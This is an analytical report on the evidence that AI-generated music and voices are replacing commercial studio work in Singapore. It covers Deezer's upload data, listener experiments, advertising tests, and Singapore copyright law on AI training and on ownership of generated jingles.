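Job advertisements for ordinary employment are less useful here. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, found little sign of a distinct AI-driven fall in US postings. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, found no reduction in total postings at American firms or in industries that had adopted more AI, but did not rule out losses in particular occupations. Neither study would detect a bank's decision to stop commissioning music, because the bank has no vacancy to withdraw.

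### How to read library music sales

Music libraries sell to the same video editors, agencies and brands as studios do, so their sales are a more relevant measure than Upwork posts. Whether those sales rise or fall would help show whether studios are losing work to AI or to tight budgets. If clients are short of money but not using AI, some should switch from commissioned music to cheaper library music, and library sales should rise. Jess Bonney of Audio Network described this happening in Australia in 2025. If clients are generating music instead, library sales should fall, probably before commissions do, because a generated track is a closer substitute for a cheap library track than for commissioned music.

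A music library's revenue can hold steady for a while after editors start replacing its tracks with AI-generated music. An editor on a flat subscription pays the same for five tracks a month as for fifty, so the library loses no revenue until the editor cancels. Downloads per subscriber would show the shift earlier. A library that adds AI tracks to its own catalogue could even keep its revenue while its composers earn less.

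### What Deezer's figures measure

The French streaming service Deezer runs software that detects fully AI-generated tracks. In April, Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reported that almost 75,000 such tracks were uploaded each day, up from about 10,000, or a tenth of uploads, in January 2025. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reported that the number had reached 90,000 a day by June and passed half of all uploads at its peak. AI tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening.

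Deezer's numbers imply that about 90,000 tracks not made by AI were uploaded a day in January 2025, 95,000 in April 2026 and roughly 90,000 that June. People were uploading about as much of their own music as before, and the AI tracks were additional, so the percentages don't show that AI is pushing human music out.

The detector seems accurate enough for this purpose. Deezer says it misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. But it generally doesn't tag music that people make with some help from AI, so the pieces Zhang drafts with AI and then reworks would probably count as human.

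Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically bots playing songs to collect royalties. If that rate still applies, AI tracks' share of all plays falls from 1 to 3 per cent to about 0.15 to 0.45 per cent when only plays by real people are counted.

Deezer attributes AI music's low share of listening to its own policy of keeping such music out of recommendations and editorial playlists, so the low share doesn't show that listeners heard these tracks and rejected them. New music of any kind also struggles to find an audience. The consulting firm OC&C estimates in *AI Musicians vs. Machines* (2026) that about 0.2 per cent of tracks attract 60 to 80 per cent of all plays. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with human-made tracks uploaded in the same week and recommended equally often.

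Playlists from other services give some idea of what happens without Deezer's restrictions. Of more than 53,000 people who switched to Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). A small share of AI music could produce that figure. If each person had 500 songs and AI tracks were scattered among them at random, only about one song in 600 would need to be AI-generated.

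The listening share will become harder to interpret because two planned measures will change what people can hear, regardless of what they might have chosen. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) announced a switch, due before the end of 2026, that will let users remove AI music from their search results. Deezer has also said it will delete AI tracks that nobody has played for six months.

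None of these figures covers music made for business clients. A bank, for example, has no reason to upload its training video's soundtrack to Deezer. Suno's users make more than seven million songs a day, according to 凤凰网, so even if every AI track that reached Deezer came from Suno, those tracks would be only about 1.3 per cent of Suno's output. Many of the other songs must be rejected drafts, but some are used in adverts and company videos, and Deezer has no way of counting those.

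Streaming services also pay musicians differently from the way clients do. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide a pool of royalties by each artist's share of plays, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), so AI tracks that attract plays take money from everyone else in the pool. The fee that a bank pays a composer doesn't come from that pool. Singapore's studios could therefore lose corporate video and jingle work to AI without any rise in AI plays on Deezer, or keep that work while AI songs top the charts.

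Streaming listeners also choose what they hear, whereas the advertiser chooses the music in an advert. OC&C reports that consumers are more tolerant of AI in background and functional music than in other uses. Much of what commercial studios sell is background music.

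## Experiments on whether listeners can tell and whether they mind

A client can safely replace a studio with AI only if its audience doesn't notice the difference or doesn't mind it. Researchers have tested both, though more often with songs and scam calls than with adverts. The best-known result, that 97 per cent of people can't tell AI music from human music, is easy to misread.

### What the 97 per cent figure means

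The figure comes from a listening test that the research firm Ipsos ran for Deezer in October 2025. According to Wendel, 9,000 adults in eight countries, none of them in South-East Asia, heard three tracks and had to decide whether each was fully AI-generated. Two of the tracks were. O'Brien points out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that anyone who got even one track wrong counted as having failed.

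Requiring listeners to label all three tracks correctly is a harsh way to mark the test. Someone who guesses has a one in eight chance of passing, so 87.5 per cent of people would fail if everyone guessed. Even a listener who labels 80 per cent of tracks correctly would fail about half the time, because the chance of getting all three right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

But guessing doesn't explain the result either. If all 9,000 listeners had flipped a coin for each track, about 1,125 would have labelled all three correctly. Only about 270 did, so something must have pushed listeners towards wrong answers. The table shows some ways of answering and the scores they would produce.

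| How people answer | Tracks labelled correctly (%) | People with all three right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips a coin for each track | 50 | 12.5 |
| Everyone calls every track human | 33 | 0 |
| Three quarters call every track human and the rest flip coins | 37.5 | 3.1 |
| Everyone has a 31 per cent chance of being right on each track | 31 | 3.0 |

The third row is plausible, since nearly all the music most people have heard was made by humans. The choice of tracks may also have misled people. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). When O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people, they labelled 43 per cent correctly and one person got all three right. Several of them recognised one of the AI songs but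 thought it was so obvious that it had to be a trap, so they called it real.

*Did a survey find that 97 percent of people can't tell* (2025), by the Singapore fact-checker Black Dot Research, rated the claim accurate, citing the survey's large sample. But the survey used only three tracks, and another three might have given a very different figure. The test does show that many people will mistake an AI rock song for a human one, which is all an advertiser needs.

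### A better test of AI music

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used more songs and had listeners compare them in pairs. Each pair matched an AI song that a Suno user had posted on Reddit with a song by an independent artist, from a collection that predates Suno. Listeners heard four pairs and said for each whether the AI song was the first, the second, both or neither, or that they couldn't tell. A fifth pair, Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a song whose lyrics say it isn't human, was used to screen out people who weren't paying attention, which left 308 listeners.

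When the researchers paired songs at random, 53 per cent of listeners who picked one song as AI-generated were right, which is no better than chance. When the paired songs sounded alike, 66 per cent were right, and 75 per cent if the songs had lyrics. These percentages leave out the 43 per cent of answers that were "both", "neither" or "can't tell". If those answers are counted as wrong, listeners identified the AI song only 34 per cent of the time.

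The similar pairs resemble what a client hears when it plays a generated track next to a studio's demo for the same brief. The client's customers hear one track, once, with nothing to compare it with. So the client may well hear a flaw that its customers won't, and some clients that still choose the studio may be paying for a difference their customers won't notice.

Listeners who explained their choices mostly mentioned vocals and lyrics, such as robotic singing or words that made no sense. Those who mentioned vocals, sound or technical quality were right more often. People who had played an instrument for over ten years and people who already knew about AI music also did better. The songs dated from July 2023 to February 2025, and Suno has released better models since, so the same listeners would probably find today's songs harder to identify.

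Musical training helps much less when there is little to hear besides the tune. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, asked 71 musically trained people whether a human, an AI, or both together had composed each of 18 short melodies. Their answers were only weakly related to the truth. If everyone judged every melody, the published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.1, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

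### Whether people recognise a synthetic voice

People do somewhat better with speech. In 2025 Barrington and colleagues played listeners real voices and copies made with commercial software. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that listeners thought a copy and the real speaker were the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was AI only about 60 per cent of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many other experiments found accuracy between 60 and 80 per cent, but that results vary a lot, and one group of university students scored only 42 per cent.

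The lowest accuracy it cites, 16 per cent, was for recordings that mix real and fake speech. This is bad news for voice actors who get called back to change a line. A client that has recorded an actor once can generate a new price or product name in the actor's voice and insert it into the old take. The actor's contract may forbid this, but hardly anyone will notice the change.

People also mistake human recordings for AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance, partly because they often made this mistake. They relied on hesitations, pauses and changes of tone, which current software can imitate. An advertiser that pays for a human voice therefore can't count on listeners recognizing it as human.

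Listeners may hear a difference in a synthetic voice even when they can't identify it as synthetic. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings that they suspected were synthetic. The participants did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech, yet their ratings of qualities such as expressiveness and how mechanical the voice sounded varied with the type of recording. A viewer might likewise find the narrator of a bank's advert a little flat without suspecting that the voice is synthetic. Detection accuracy wouldn't measure that effect, so advertisers need to test the adverts themselves.

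### Whether a synthetic voice weakens an advert

In May and June 2026, the research firm Crowd React Media tested whether radio listeners respond differently to human and AI voices. The voice actor Neil Wilson read two radio scripts, one promoting a petrol gift card giveaway and one reminding people about Mother's Day, and the firm made an AI version of each. Half of the 1,326 American radio listeners heard Wilson and half heard the AI, without knowing which. The two scored almost the same for trust, energy and likability, according to Radio Ink's *Study* (2026).

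Over 600 people heard each version, so even a fairly small difference should have shown up. But the test used one actor and two cheerful scripts, and a bank apologising for an outage would need a different performance. Opinions also shifted significantly once listeners learned a voice was AI, according to Radio Online's *Study*.

The advertising company WPP Media also compared human and synthetic voices in adverts. People rated adverts higher when they believed the voice was human, but adverts with synthetic voices did as well on brand engagement and on how likely people said they were to buy.

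In Britain, the advertising platform Azerion commissioned a test with 3,000 people and two household brands. PPC Land's *Azerion study finds AI ad voices fool 37% of listeners* (2026) reports that AI voices with regional accents (Geordie, Scottish, Yorkshire and Welsh) raised people's willingness to recommend the brand by much more than neutral human or AI voices did. But Azerion's *AI audio ads match human voiceovers; regional (AI) accents amplify impact* lists no version read by a human with a regional accent. A Yorkshire actor might have done as well or better, so the result is evidence for regional accents rather than for AI. Azerion sells advertising space, and cheap local versions of adverts would help it sell more.

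Studio Resonate, the in-house audio agency of SiriusXM Media, got a less favourable result when it surveyed 1,300 Americans. According to ContentGrip's *Studio Resonate reveals the real impact of AI voices in advertising*, human voices led on brand appeal, and calling a voice AI could make a brand seem less trustworthy even when the voice was human. An audio agency has an interest in this finding, but it is consistent with the other two American results. In all three, listeners reacted more to what they believed about a voice than to the voice itself.

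### Generated music under moving pictures

Tests of music in adverts are harder to find than tests of voices. In one of the closest, *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025) replaced the sound in 14 videos of up to 23 seconds, including an ice-cream advert and a promotional film about supercars. One group of viewers heard human-composed film music. Two other groups heard music from Stable Audio, made with detailed prompts for one group and simple ratings of the emotion wanted for the other.

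The 88 viewers reported about the same level of positive or negative feeling whichever soundtrack they heard. They found the AI music more arousing and the human music more familiar. Their pupils also widened more with the AI music, which can be a sign of attention or mental effort but doesn't mean they liked it.

Each group had only 29 or 30 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. The human soundtracks were excerpts from an existing collection of film music, and the researchers used ChatGPT to find the one that best matched each video's mood, much as an editor chooses library music. The result suggests that AI music, even from early 2024 tools, could replace a library track under a short video, but the experiment didn't test whether a composer writing for the video would have done better.

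Composers may keep an advantage where a scene needs a strong and specific emotion. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 listener studies, including one that compared 16 human pieces with 16 Suno instrumentals. Its 283 listeners recognised ecstasy, rage and terror more accurately in the human music, but there was no significant difference for grief. Music that conveys terror might suit a film trailer, but a bank's web film would almost never need it.

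### What an AI label changes

To find out whether people mind AI itself, researchers play everyone the same recording and change only what they say about its origin, so any difference in the ratings must come from the label. He and Sun concluded that labelling music as AI-generated often lowers how much listeners like it and how good they think it is, but affects their immediate emotional responses less consistently.

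The effect of disclosing AI involvement seems to depend on genre. *AI composer bias* (2023) found that telling people an AI had composed a piece made them like it less if it was classical but made no difference if it was electronic. In another study that He and Sun reviewed, 120 people rated the same classical piano recordings lower when they thought an AI was playing. If this pattern holds for adverts, a client that discloses AI music would risk more with a solo piano piece than with an electronic track.

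The evidence on pop is less settled. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment with human and AI songs. Without labels, people were keener to hear the AI songs again than the human ones. Telling them that songs were AI-made reduced both that wish and the amount they would pay to listen, mainly among pop listeners.

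In a Singapore experiment, Chia, Hartanto and Tong played 64 university students eight 30-second excerpts of cheerful pop, all made by Suno. They credited half to invented humans such as "Victoria Moore" and half to invented AIs such as "TuneSoft". Students reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy for the songs with AI labels, and the labels made no clear difference to whether they would buy the song (Hedrih, 2025, *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias*).

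This is rare evidence from Singapore, and the excerpts were as long as a typical advert. But the students averaged about 20 years old, and most of the bank's customers are older. The researchers also dropped 26 of the 90 participants, who had guessed the study's purpose or not paid attention. That is normal practice, but the people who guessed may have been the ones who think most about AI.

Labels can also affect whether listeners imagine a story. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, played 300 American adults eight one-minute instrumental pieces, half composed by humans and half by AI, and randomly labelled each as human or AI. People imagined a story for 57 per cent of pieces labelled human and 50 per cent of those labelled AI. Whether a human or AI had actually composed the piece made no significant difference. However, a computer played every piece on a synthetic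 piano, which removed whatever a live pianist would have added. The drop of seven percentage points probably matters less in an advert, where the pictures already tell the story, than in a concert.

All these effects depend on people knowing that AI was involved. Singapore's advertising regulator opposes indiscriminate AI labels, so the audience for a bank's web film would usually find out only if the bank announced it or somebody exposed it.

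### What people say about AI music and what they do

Listeners respond more negatively to AI music in surveys than in blind tests. The American data company Luminate asks US consumers whether AI makes them more or less interested in music. Net interest, the share more interested minus the share less interested, fell from minus 13 to minus 20 per cent between May and November 2025, according to Michigan Public. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reports 24 per cent more interested and 44 per cent less interested in its September survey, a net figure of minus 20, so most or all of the fall had probably happened by then. Among the youngest consumers, the net figure fell by about ten points.

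These are stated attitudes. The question draws attention to AI, and respondents give up nothing by disapproving. Someone watching a bank's film isn't thinking about who made the music, and will choose a savings account mainly by its interest rate.

In a set of experiments, the marketing researcher Andrew Edelblum and his student Joshua Poe found that 88 per cent of consumers said they preferred human-made music in principle. But after listening for up to a minute, people rated the same AI-generated song equally highly whether it was labelled as AI-made or human-made, according to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026). The same was not true of poetry. The abstract of their paper, *Liking Without Endorsing*, argues that this is because people judge music more by how it feels, so their beliefs about who wrote it matter less.

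Even people who enjoyed the AI music were still 15 to 25 per cent less willing to endorse it by replaying it, exploring the artist or sharing it. Few clients need anyone to share the music from a training video, but a supermarket that wants children to sing its jingle needs something like an endorsement, so it would have more to lose if people knew that AI wrote the jingle.

In Adobe's *Consumer perceptions of AI-generated music in advertising*, 56 per cent of consumers said that AI music or voices in a brand's adverts made them less inclined to buy. The survey covered 850 consumers, according to ContentGrip's *AI-generated music in ads*. Adobe sells AI tools, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this result. Yet only 7 per cent said AI music made adverts less emotionally engaging, which suggests that most of the objection is to the idea of AI rather than to the sound. WPP Media's listeners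 heard actual adverts and were as ready to buy after a synthetic voice as after a human one.

Purchase intent is self-reported, though, and people often don't buy what they say they will. A brand could get better evidence by running the human version of an advert in half its markets and the AI version in the other half, then comparing sales.

### From English songs to a Singapore advert

AI music should generally be harder to notice in a 30-second advert than in the song tests. Participants in the study by Figueiredo and colleagues were told to listen for AI and spent about three minutes on each pair. People watching an advert hear the music for only half a minute, have no reason to suspect AI and are following a narrator. Much advert music is also instrumental, so it lacks the singing and lyrics that helped people identify AI songs. Sung jingles are an exception because their words are meant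 to be heard, and a mispronounced brand name would stand out immediately.

In an advert, an AI-generated voice is easier to notice than AI-generated music, because the narrator is mixed in front of everything else and the audience has to follow every word.

Language could matter more than length. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a test in which 529 English and Mandarin speakers correctly told real speech from fake 73 per cent of the time, so working in Mandarin doesn't obviously protect actors from AI competition. But listeners who can't reliably identify a fake may still notice that a Mandarin voice comes from Beijing and not Singapore, which the test didn't measure.

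People are better at spotting voice clones in their native language, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*. In a four-language campaign, a marketing manager who speaks only English and Mandarin may therefore approve a Tamil voice that sounds wrong to Tamil speakers. Singaporeans quickly spotted wrong flags in National Day artwork this year, and they would probably notice a wrong accent just as quickly.

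The American and British advert tests don't show how well synthetic voices work in Malay, Tamil or Singapore English. Software companies probably have fewer recordings to learn from in these than in American English or standard Mandarin, so the voices may well be weaker, but a client should check. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) used a method that would help. It cloned speakers with various English accents using ElevenLabs and Speechify. Participants heard each clone alongside the real speaker, rated how natural both sounded and then judged how well the accents matched. The separate ratings are useful because a voice can sound human but still foreign. A bank could run the same test with a few dozen Tamil-speaking customers for less than the cost of redoing a campaign.

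AI music in other languages needs similar checks. In a test of Japanese pop included in He and Sun's review, 101 people had difficulty telling AI songs from human ones but judged the human songs more emotionally intense. The AI and human songs were different pieces, so the choice of songs may explain some of that gap.

### Which jobs look easiest and hardest to replace

Instrumental music under narration looks easiest to replace, especially in web films and training videos. The audience hears it once, at low volume, without the vocals that make AI recognizable, and nobody tells them where it came from. Judging by the Crowd React test, short, friendly voice-overs in a widely spoken variety of English come next. Small corrections to an existing voice recording may be the least noticeable use.

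Sung jingles should be harder to replace with AI, particularly in Malay or Tamil, because clients are buying the voice and the words. Dialogue that depends on Singapore English should also be harder to replace, since one wrongly stressed word can ruin a joke. These are inferences from what listeners notice in other tests, and a good result for a synthetic Tamil voice would weaken them. Film and trailer music that has to express an exact emotion at an exact moment also looks safer, and the evidence for this is somewhat better.

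Some clients hire human musicians partly so that they can tell people about it. A tourism campaign might name its singer, or a bank might film the orchestra that plays its theme. Blind tests can't measure what that is worth because they hide the performer's identity. The label experiments suggest that it is worth something for classical music and perhaps very little for an electronic track aimed at 20-year-olds.

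## Singapore's copyright law and public support for AI use

Singapore's copyright law treats generated jingles differently from those written by composers, even if shoppers can't tell them apart. A client can buy full ownership of a composer's jingle but may own very little of a generated one. The law is more favourable to the companies that build the generators. Under certain conditions, the Copyright Act 2021 lets them train on other people's music without permission or payment.

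### What the training exception allows

Developers copy many recordings to train a music generator, and this normally requires the copyright owners' permission. Singapore's Copyright Act makes an exception for computational data analysis, which includes using a program to extract and analyse information from a work, and using the work as an example to improve a program. The exception covers musical works, sound recordings and recordings of performances.

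LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis* sets out the conditions. A developer may make and use a copy of a work only to analyse it or prepare it for analysis, and may share the copy only so that others can check the results or collaborate on related research. The developer needs lawful access to the source material, so they can't bypass a paywall to get it. The source material generally can't be pirated, although a developer who didn't know it was pirated may still qualify.

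None of the conditions excludes commercial training. The Ministry of Law's *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (August 2026) confirms that companies can use the exception for profit and to build generative AI. Some people had doubted that it applied to generative AI because Parliament passed the Act more than a year before ChatGPT came out. But the exception covers only training, so it gives no protection if the finished model reproduces someone's song.

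Composers can't opt out by contract. Under section 187, which Legal Wires quotes, a contract term is void to the extent that it excludes or restricts the exception, "directly or indirectly". A studio that posts its showreel on an open web page therefore probably can't keep developers away by forbidding AI training in its terms of use. It can't rely on robots.txt either, a file that asks automated programs not to copy a site, because compliance is voluntary. A password or paywall works better. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, the government refused technology companies' request for permission to get around such barriers for data analysis, partly to encourage paid licences for training data.

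Some contract terms are harder to classify, such as one that allows only personal use of a track and doesn't mention AI. MinLaw asked the public whether such a term indirectly restricts the exception. What counts as lawful access is also unclear. The Act gives breaching a database's terms of use as an example of unlawful access, but the Singapore Academy of Law, a professional body for judges and lawyers, thinks a breach of contract may not be "unlawful" in the legal sense. Its *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (2026) suggests amending the Act to settle the point in rights owners' favour.

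The exception applies only to activities connected with Singapore. If Suno, an American company, trains its models in the United States, whether the training is legal depends on American law, even when the customer is a Singapore bank.

### The dispute over the exception

Musicians are concerned about the use of copyrighted songs to train AI, CNA reported in *Musicians raise concerns over use of copyrighted songs to train AI models* (2026), nine days before its story on the studios. Composers of adverts have a particular reason to object, because a developer can use their old jingles, without paying them, to build software that competes with them for new work.

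Edwin Tong, then Second Minister for Law, addressed this sort of concern when Parliament debated the Act in 2021. He said computational data analysis treats works as data points and doesn't use their expression, which is what copyright protects. He concluded that it doesn't harm rights owners' commercial interests. His description fits image recognition software, the Act's own example, better than it fits a music generator. The Singapore Academy of Law found nothing in the Act's wording that limits analysis to uses that avoid a work's expression, and thought some analysis would be impossible without using it. MinLaw now accepts that AI output increasingly substitutes for existing works.

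The government's other reasons don't depend on that claim. Tong told Parliament that the exception would spare developers from having to seek permission from each rights owner and would help Singapore's AI industry grow. The government also defended voiding contract terms, arguing that an analysis becomes less useful, or even biased, if contracts exclude some databases.

SIIA (2024), a trade association whose members license information for AI models, objected to voiding contract terms. MinLaw considers licences and the exception complementary, because owners can still charge for access to material behind a paywall. Some developers pay anyway, as Wubble does for its studio recordings. But a composer can't put a jingle behind a paywall once anyone can hear it in an online advert, so the composer may have little access left to sell.

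MinLaw extended its consultation by two weeks, to 5 November 2026. It asked how to clarify and refine the exception, not whether to abolish it. Tong, now Minister for Law, did express some sympathy for creators. *Can copyrighted works be used to train AI?* (Chee, 2026) reports his view that large-scale AI use of creative works is not good in the long term without a framework that considers how those works come to exist.

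### Whether a client can own a generated jingle

In Singapore, a tune or lyric has copyright only if a human wrote it. The Court of Appeal held in *Asia Pacific Publishing v Pioneers & Leaders* (2011) that the purpose of copyright is to encourage "the creativity of natural authors", meaning human beings. In *Global Yellow Pages v Promedia Directories* (2017), it required a causal connection between the work and "the engagement of the human intellect". Neither case was about generative AI.

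Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of copyright subsistence in light of generative AI* (2026) argues that a person who prompts an AI tool can meet this test if they put in enough intellectual effort and that effort shapes the expression as well as the idea. Asking for a picture of "a cat" supplies only an idea, while asking for a photorealistic portrait of a calico-coloured tabby with green eyes on a sunny windowsill goes some way towards describing the expression. In music, "cheerful supermarket jingle with ukulele" is closer to the first prompt. A client who types in its own lyrics has a much better claim to copyright, at least in the words.

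*Three Obstacles to AI-Generated Content Copyrightability* (He, 2026) disagrees, arguing that people who only write prompts lack meaningful control over the result and that copyright would give them a windfall. According to MinLaw, the US Copyright Office does not consider prompting alone enough for copyright, while the Beijing Internet Court has accepted repeated prompting and adjustment as evidence of creative judgement. Jeremy Monteiro, who chairs the royalty society COMPASS, would set a stricter standard than either, saying in its *Detik Semasa* (2026) that the melody and lyrics should be "100% human" and that anything else is a product of machinery.

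Copyright may protect an AI-generated recording even if it does not protect the tune. The law gives rights in a recording to its "maker", which can be a company, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The intersection of AI and IP law*. A client might therefore be able to stop others from copying the audio file but not from singing the tune.

Clients don't automatically own commissioned music either. The MP Sylvia Lim told Parliament that creators own the rights in their work even when someone has paid for it, which many creators don't know (Lim, 2025, *Safeguarding IP Rights of Creatives*). A client that wants to own a jingle has to get the rights from the studio in writing. The company behind an AI tool, unlike the studio, may have no rights to sell.

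### What happens if a rival copies the jingle

Suppose a supermarket asks an AI music generator for "a cheerful 20-second jingle about fresh fish, ukulele, female singer" and uses the first result. If a rival chain then hires a singer to record the same jingle with its own name in the lyric, the supermarket probably can't use copyright to stop it, because no human wrote the tune or the words.

Suppose the supermarket had first given the generated jingle to a composer, who wrote a new tune and words for the chorus, left the verse unchanged, recorded a singer and transferred the rights to the supermarket. The table shows the supermarket's probable legal position in each case.

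| What the rival does | Jingle from a single prompt | Jingle with a rewritten chorus |
|---|---|---|
| Re-records the chorus | No claim | A claim, because a human wrote the chorus |
| Re-records the verse | No claim | No claim |
| Copies the audio file | A possible claim, if the supermarket counts as the recording's maker | A claim to the recording and the chorus |

The rewritten jingle still has weaker protection than one a composer wrote from scratch. MinLaw reports that participants in the Academy's roundtables thought other people would have more room to borrow from AI-assisted works, especially the parts the AI supplied. The supermarket would also have to show which parts the composer wrote. *How does Singapore law treat AI-generated content that may infringe copyright?* (2025), a guide from the government's intellectual property office (IPOS), recommends keeping the prompts, the original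 output and any edits.

In practice, the rival may not know that software wrote the jingle. Singapore has no copyright register, so the question of who or what wrote a piece of music generally arises only if someone disputes the copyright in a lawsuit. A letter from the supermarket's lawyers might be enough to scare the rival off. A client running a national campaign wouldn't want to depend on that, but a company making a training video would hardly care if someone copied the background music.

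### When a generated jingle resembles an existing song

A client can also infringe copyright. According to IPOS, a business that prompts an AI tool can be liable if the output reproduces a substantial part of an existing work, and sharing that output online can be a further infringement. Imitating a general style is not enough to infringe copyright.

Courts also look for a causal connection with the original. They can infer one if the two works are very similar and either the user or the AI system had access to the original. A marketing manager who has never heard a song might therefore be liable for copying it if the generator was trained on it. No Singapore court had decided a case about infringing AI output when IPOS wrote its guide. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of copyright infringement in light of generative AI* (2026) recommends leaving the law as it is and letting the courts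 work out the details.

IPOS advises users to check whether a tool's provider will indemnify them (cover their losses) if a rights owner sues. Microsoft and Adobe offer this under certain conditions. A client can ask a studio for a similar promise, though a four-person studio may not have the money to honour it.

### What protects a voice actor

Copyright doesn't protect the sound of a person's voice, but voice actors have rights in their performances. The Act protects live readings of literary works if they take place in Singapore or if the reader is a Singapore citizen or resident. An advert's script could well count as a literary work, and a studio session presumably counts as live. These rights help an actor when someone copies a recording, but much less when someone uses a clone of the actor's voice to read a new script, because the actor never gave that performance.

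Making the clone involves copying the actor's recordings, but the training exception covers recordings of performances too. A developer with lawful access can probably train on them without the actor's consent. Section 187 may also void a clause in the actor's contract that forbids AI training. A clause that forbids the client from using or selling a synthetic copy of the voice looks safer, because the exception covers the analysis and not the use of the finished clone.

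The exception is less helpful to a client that uploads an actor's old sessions to a cloning service, because it doesn't let a company give its copies to an outside firm for analysis. The Singapore Academy of Law has suggested allowing this outsourcing. The change would make sense for companies that can't build their own AI systems, but it would also remove an obstacle to cloning actors' voices.

Outside copyright, Singapore law gives people no general right to control the use of their voice. An actor might sue for passing off if a clone misled the public into thinking the actor had endorsed a product, but this mainly helps famous people. Data protection law may also help, since a recording of an identifiable person can be personal data. For an ordinary narrator, a carefully written contract is probably the best protection, but it binds only the client who signed it, so it would not have stopped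 strangers from cloning Shen Anyu's voice.

### Lawsuits and licensing deals

The big record companies disagree about how to deal with Suno. *The music industry is slowly making peace with AI* (Ang, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Universal and Sony were suing Suno for copyright infringement. Warner instead signed a licensing deal in November 2025 that lets Suno train new models on licensed music. Warner's artists can choose to let Suno use their names, voices and likenesses in return for payment.

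In February 2026, figures from groups including the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance called on the music community to reject the company Suno, according to Waworuntu (2026) in *Industry figures address AI-generated music in Say No to Suno open letter*.

American courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is legal. Chee reported that a judge found the AI company Anthropic had made fair use of printed books it bought and scanned. But Anthropic had to pay authors US$1.5 billion because it had also used millions of pirated e-books. How a company obtained its training material can therefore matter as much as how it used it, including under Singapore's exception.

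The lawsuits against Suno do not target businesses that use its songs. A client's main risk is that the tool will change. Udio's customers lost the ability to download songs after it settled with Universal, and a generator that has to pay for licences may raise its prices. A client halfway through a campaign could be unable to make a matching version of its jingle.

A licensing deal with Warner doesn't guarantee that a track is safe to use, because Warner can't give permission for a generated song that copies one of Universal's. The deal also does little for Singapore's commercial composers, because the payments go to Warner and its artists, and few jingles belong to a record company.

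### Tax relief, grants and training

Singapore's tax system favours spending on AI. The Budget of February 2026 extended the Enterprise Innovation Scheme, a form of tax relief, to AI. Companies can deduct 400 per cent of their qualifying AI spending, up to S$50,000 of it a year, from taxable income for the 2027 and 2028 years of assessment. At the corporate tax rate of 17 per cent, S$1,000 of qualifying spending reduces a company's tax by S$680, compared with S$170 for an ordinary expense of the same amount, such as a composer's fee.

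The extra relief makes little difference for music. Suno's Premier plan costs about S$460 a year. If it qualified, the extra relief would be worth about S$230. In the earlier example, generated music saved the bank S$5,900 on one film, so the bank would hardly need a tax incentive to switch. The relief matters more for expensive systems that a large marketing department might use. A studio could also claim the relief for its own AI tools, but would get no immediate benefit in a year when it made a loss.

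Public support for creative workers is mainly training. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) told Parliament that courses teach media professionals to use AI in writing, production and editing. Singaporeans aged 40 and over also received S$4,000 of SkillsFuture credit in 2024 to spend on selected courses. IPOS runs a free legal clinic, and in August 2024 it signed a three-year agreement with VICPA, the creative freelancers' association, to support intellectual property education.

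The government also supports media companies that want to experiment. IMDA's Digital Content and Capability Development Programme covers AI-generated content and micro-dramas made for phones. The programme could help a music studio's clients more than the studio, because a production company that learns to make a whole drama with AI may no longer need a composer or voice actors.

### Whether the policy protects creative work

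Some media scholars think Singapore's policy does too little to protect creative workers. In preliminary findings from official documents published between 2019 and 2024, they saw support for technical training but little help for freelancers whose industry is changing. They also criticised the copyright exception for AI training for favouring AI developers. They argued that without measures to credit creators and protect cultural diversity, global technology companies could gain at local creators' expense.

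The official view of AI and jobs is more optimistic. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Safeguarding jobs amid AI-driven automation* (2026) called the labour market resilient and noted that resident employment had grown faster in 2025 than in 2024. Companies that adopted AI reported redesigning jobs, creating AI roles and redeploying workers rather than cutting employment, according to the ministry's *Written Answer to PQ on breakdown of AI-adopting firms by firm size*. In 2026, 76.4 per cent of firms with more than 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 27.2 per cent of those with fewer than 200.

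These answers don't address the studios' complaint, because a bank that replaces an outside composer with an AI tool doesn't cut any of its own staff. The bank might even report a redesigned job if a junior marketer now generates the music.

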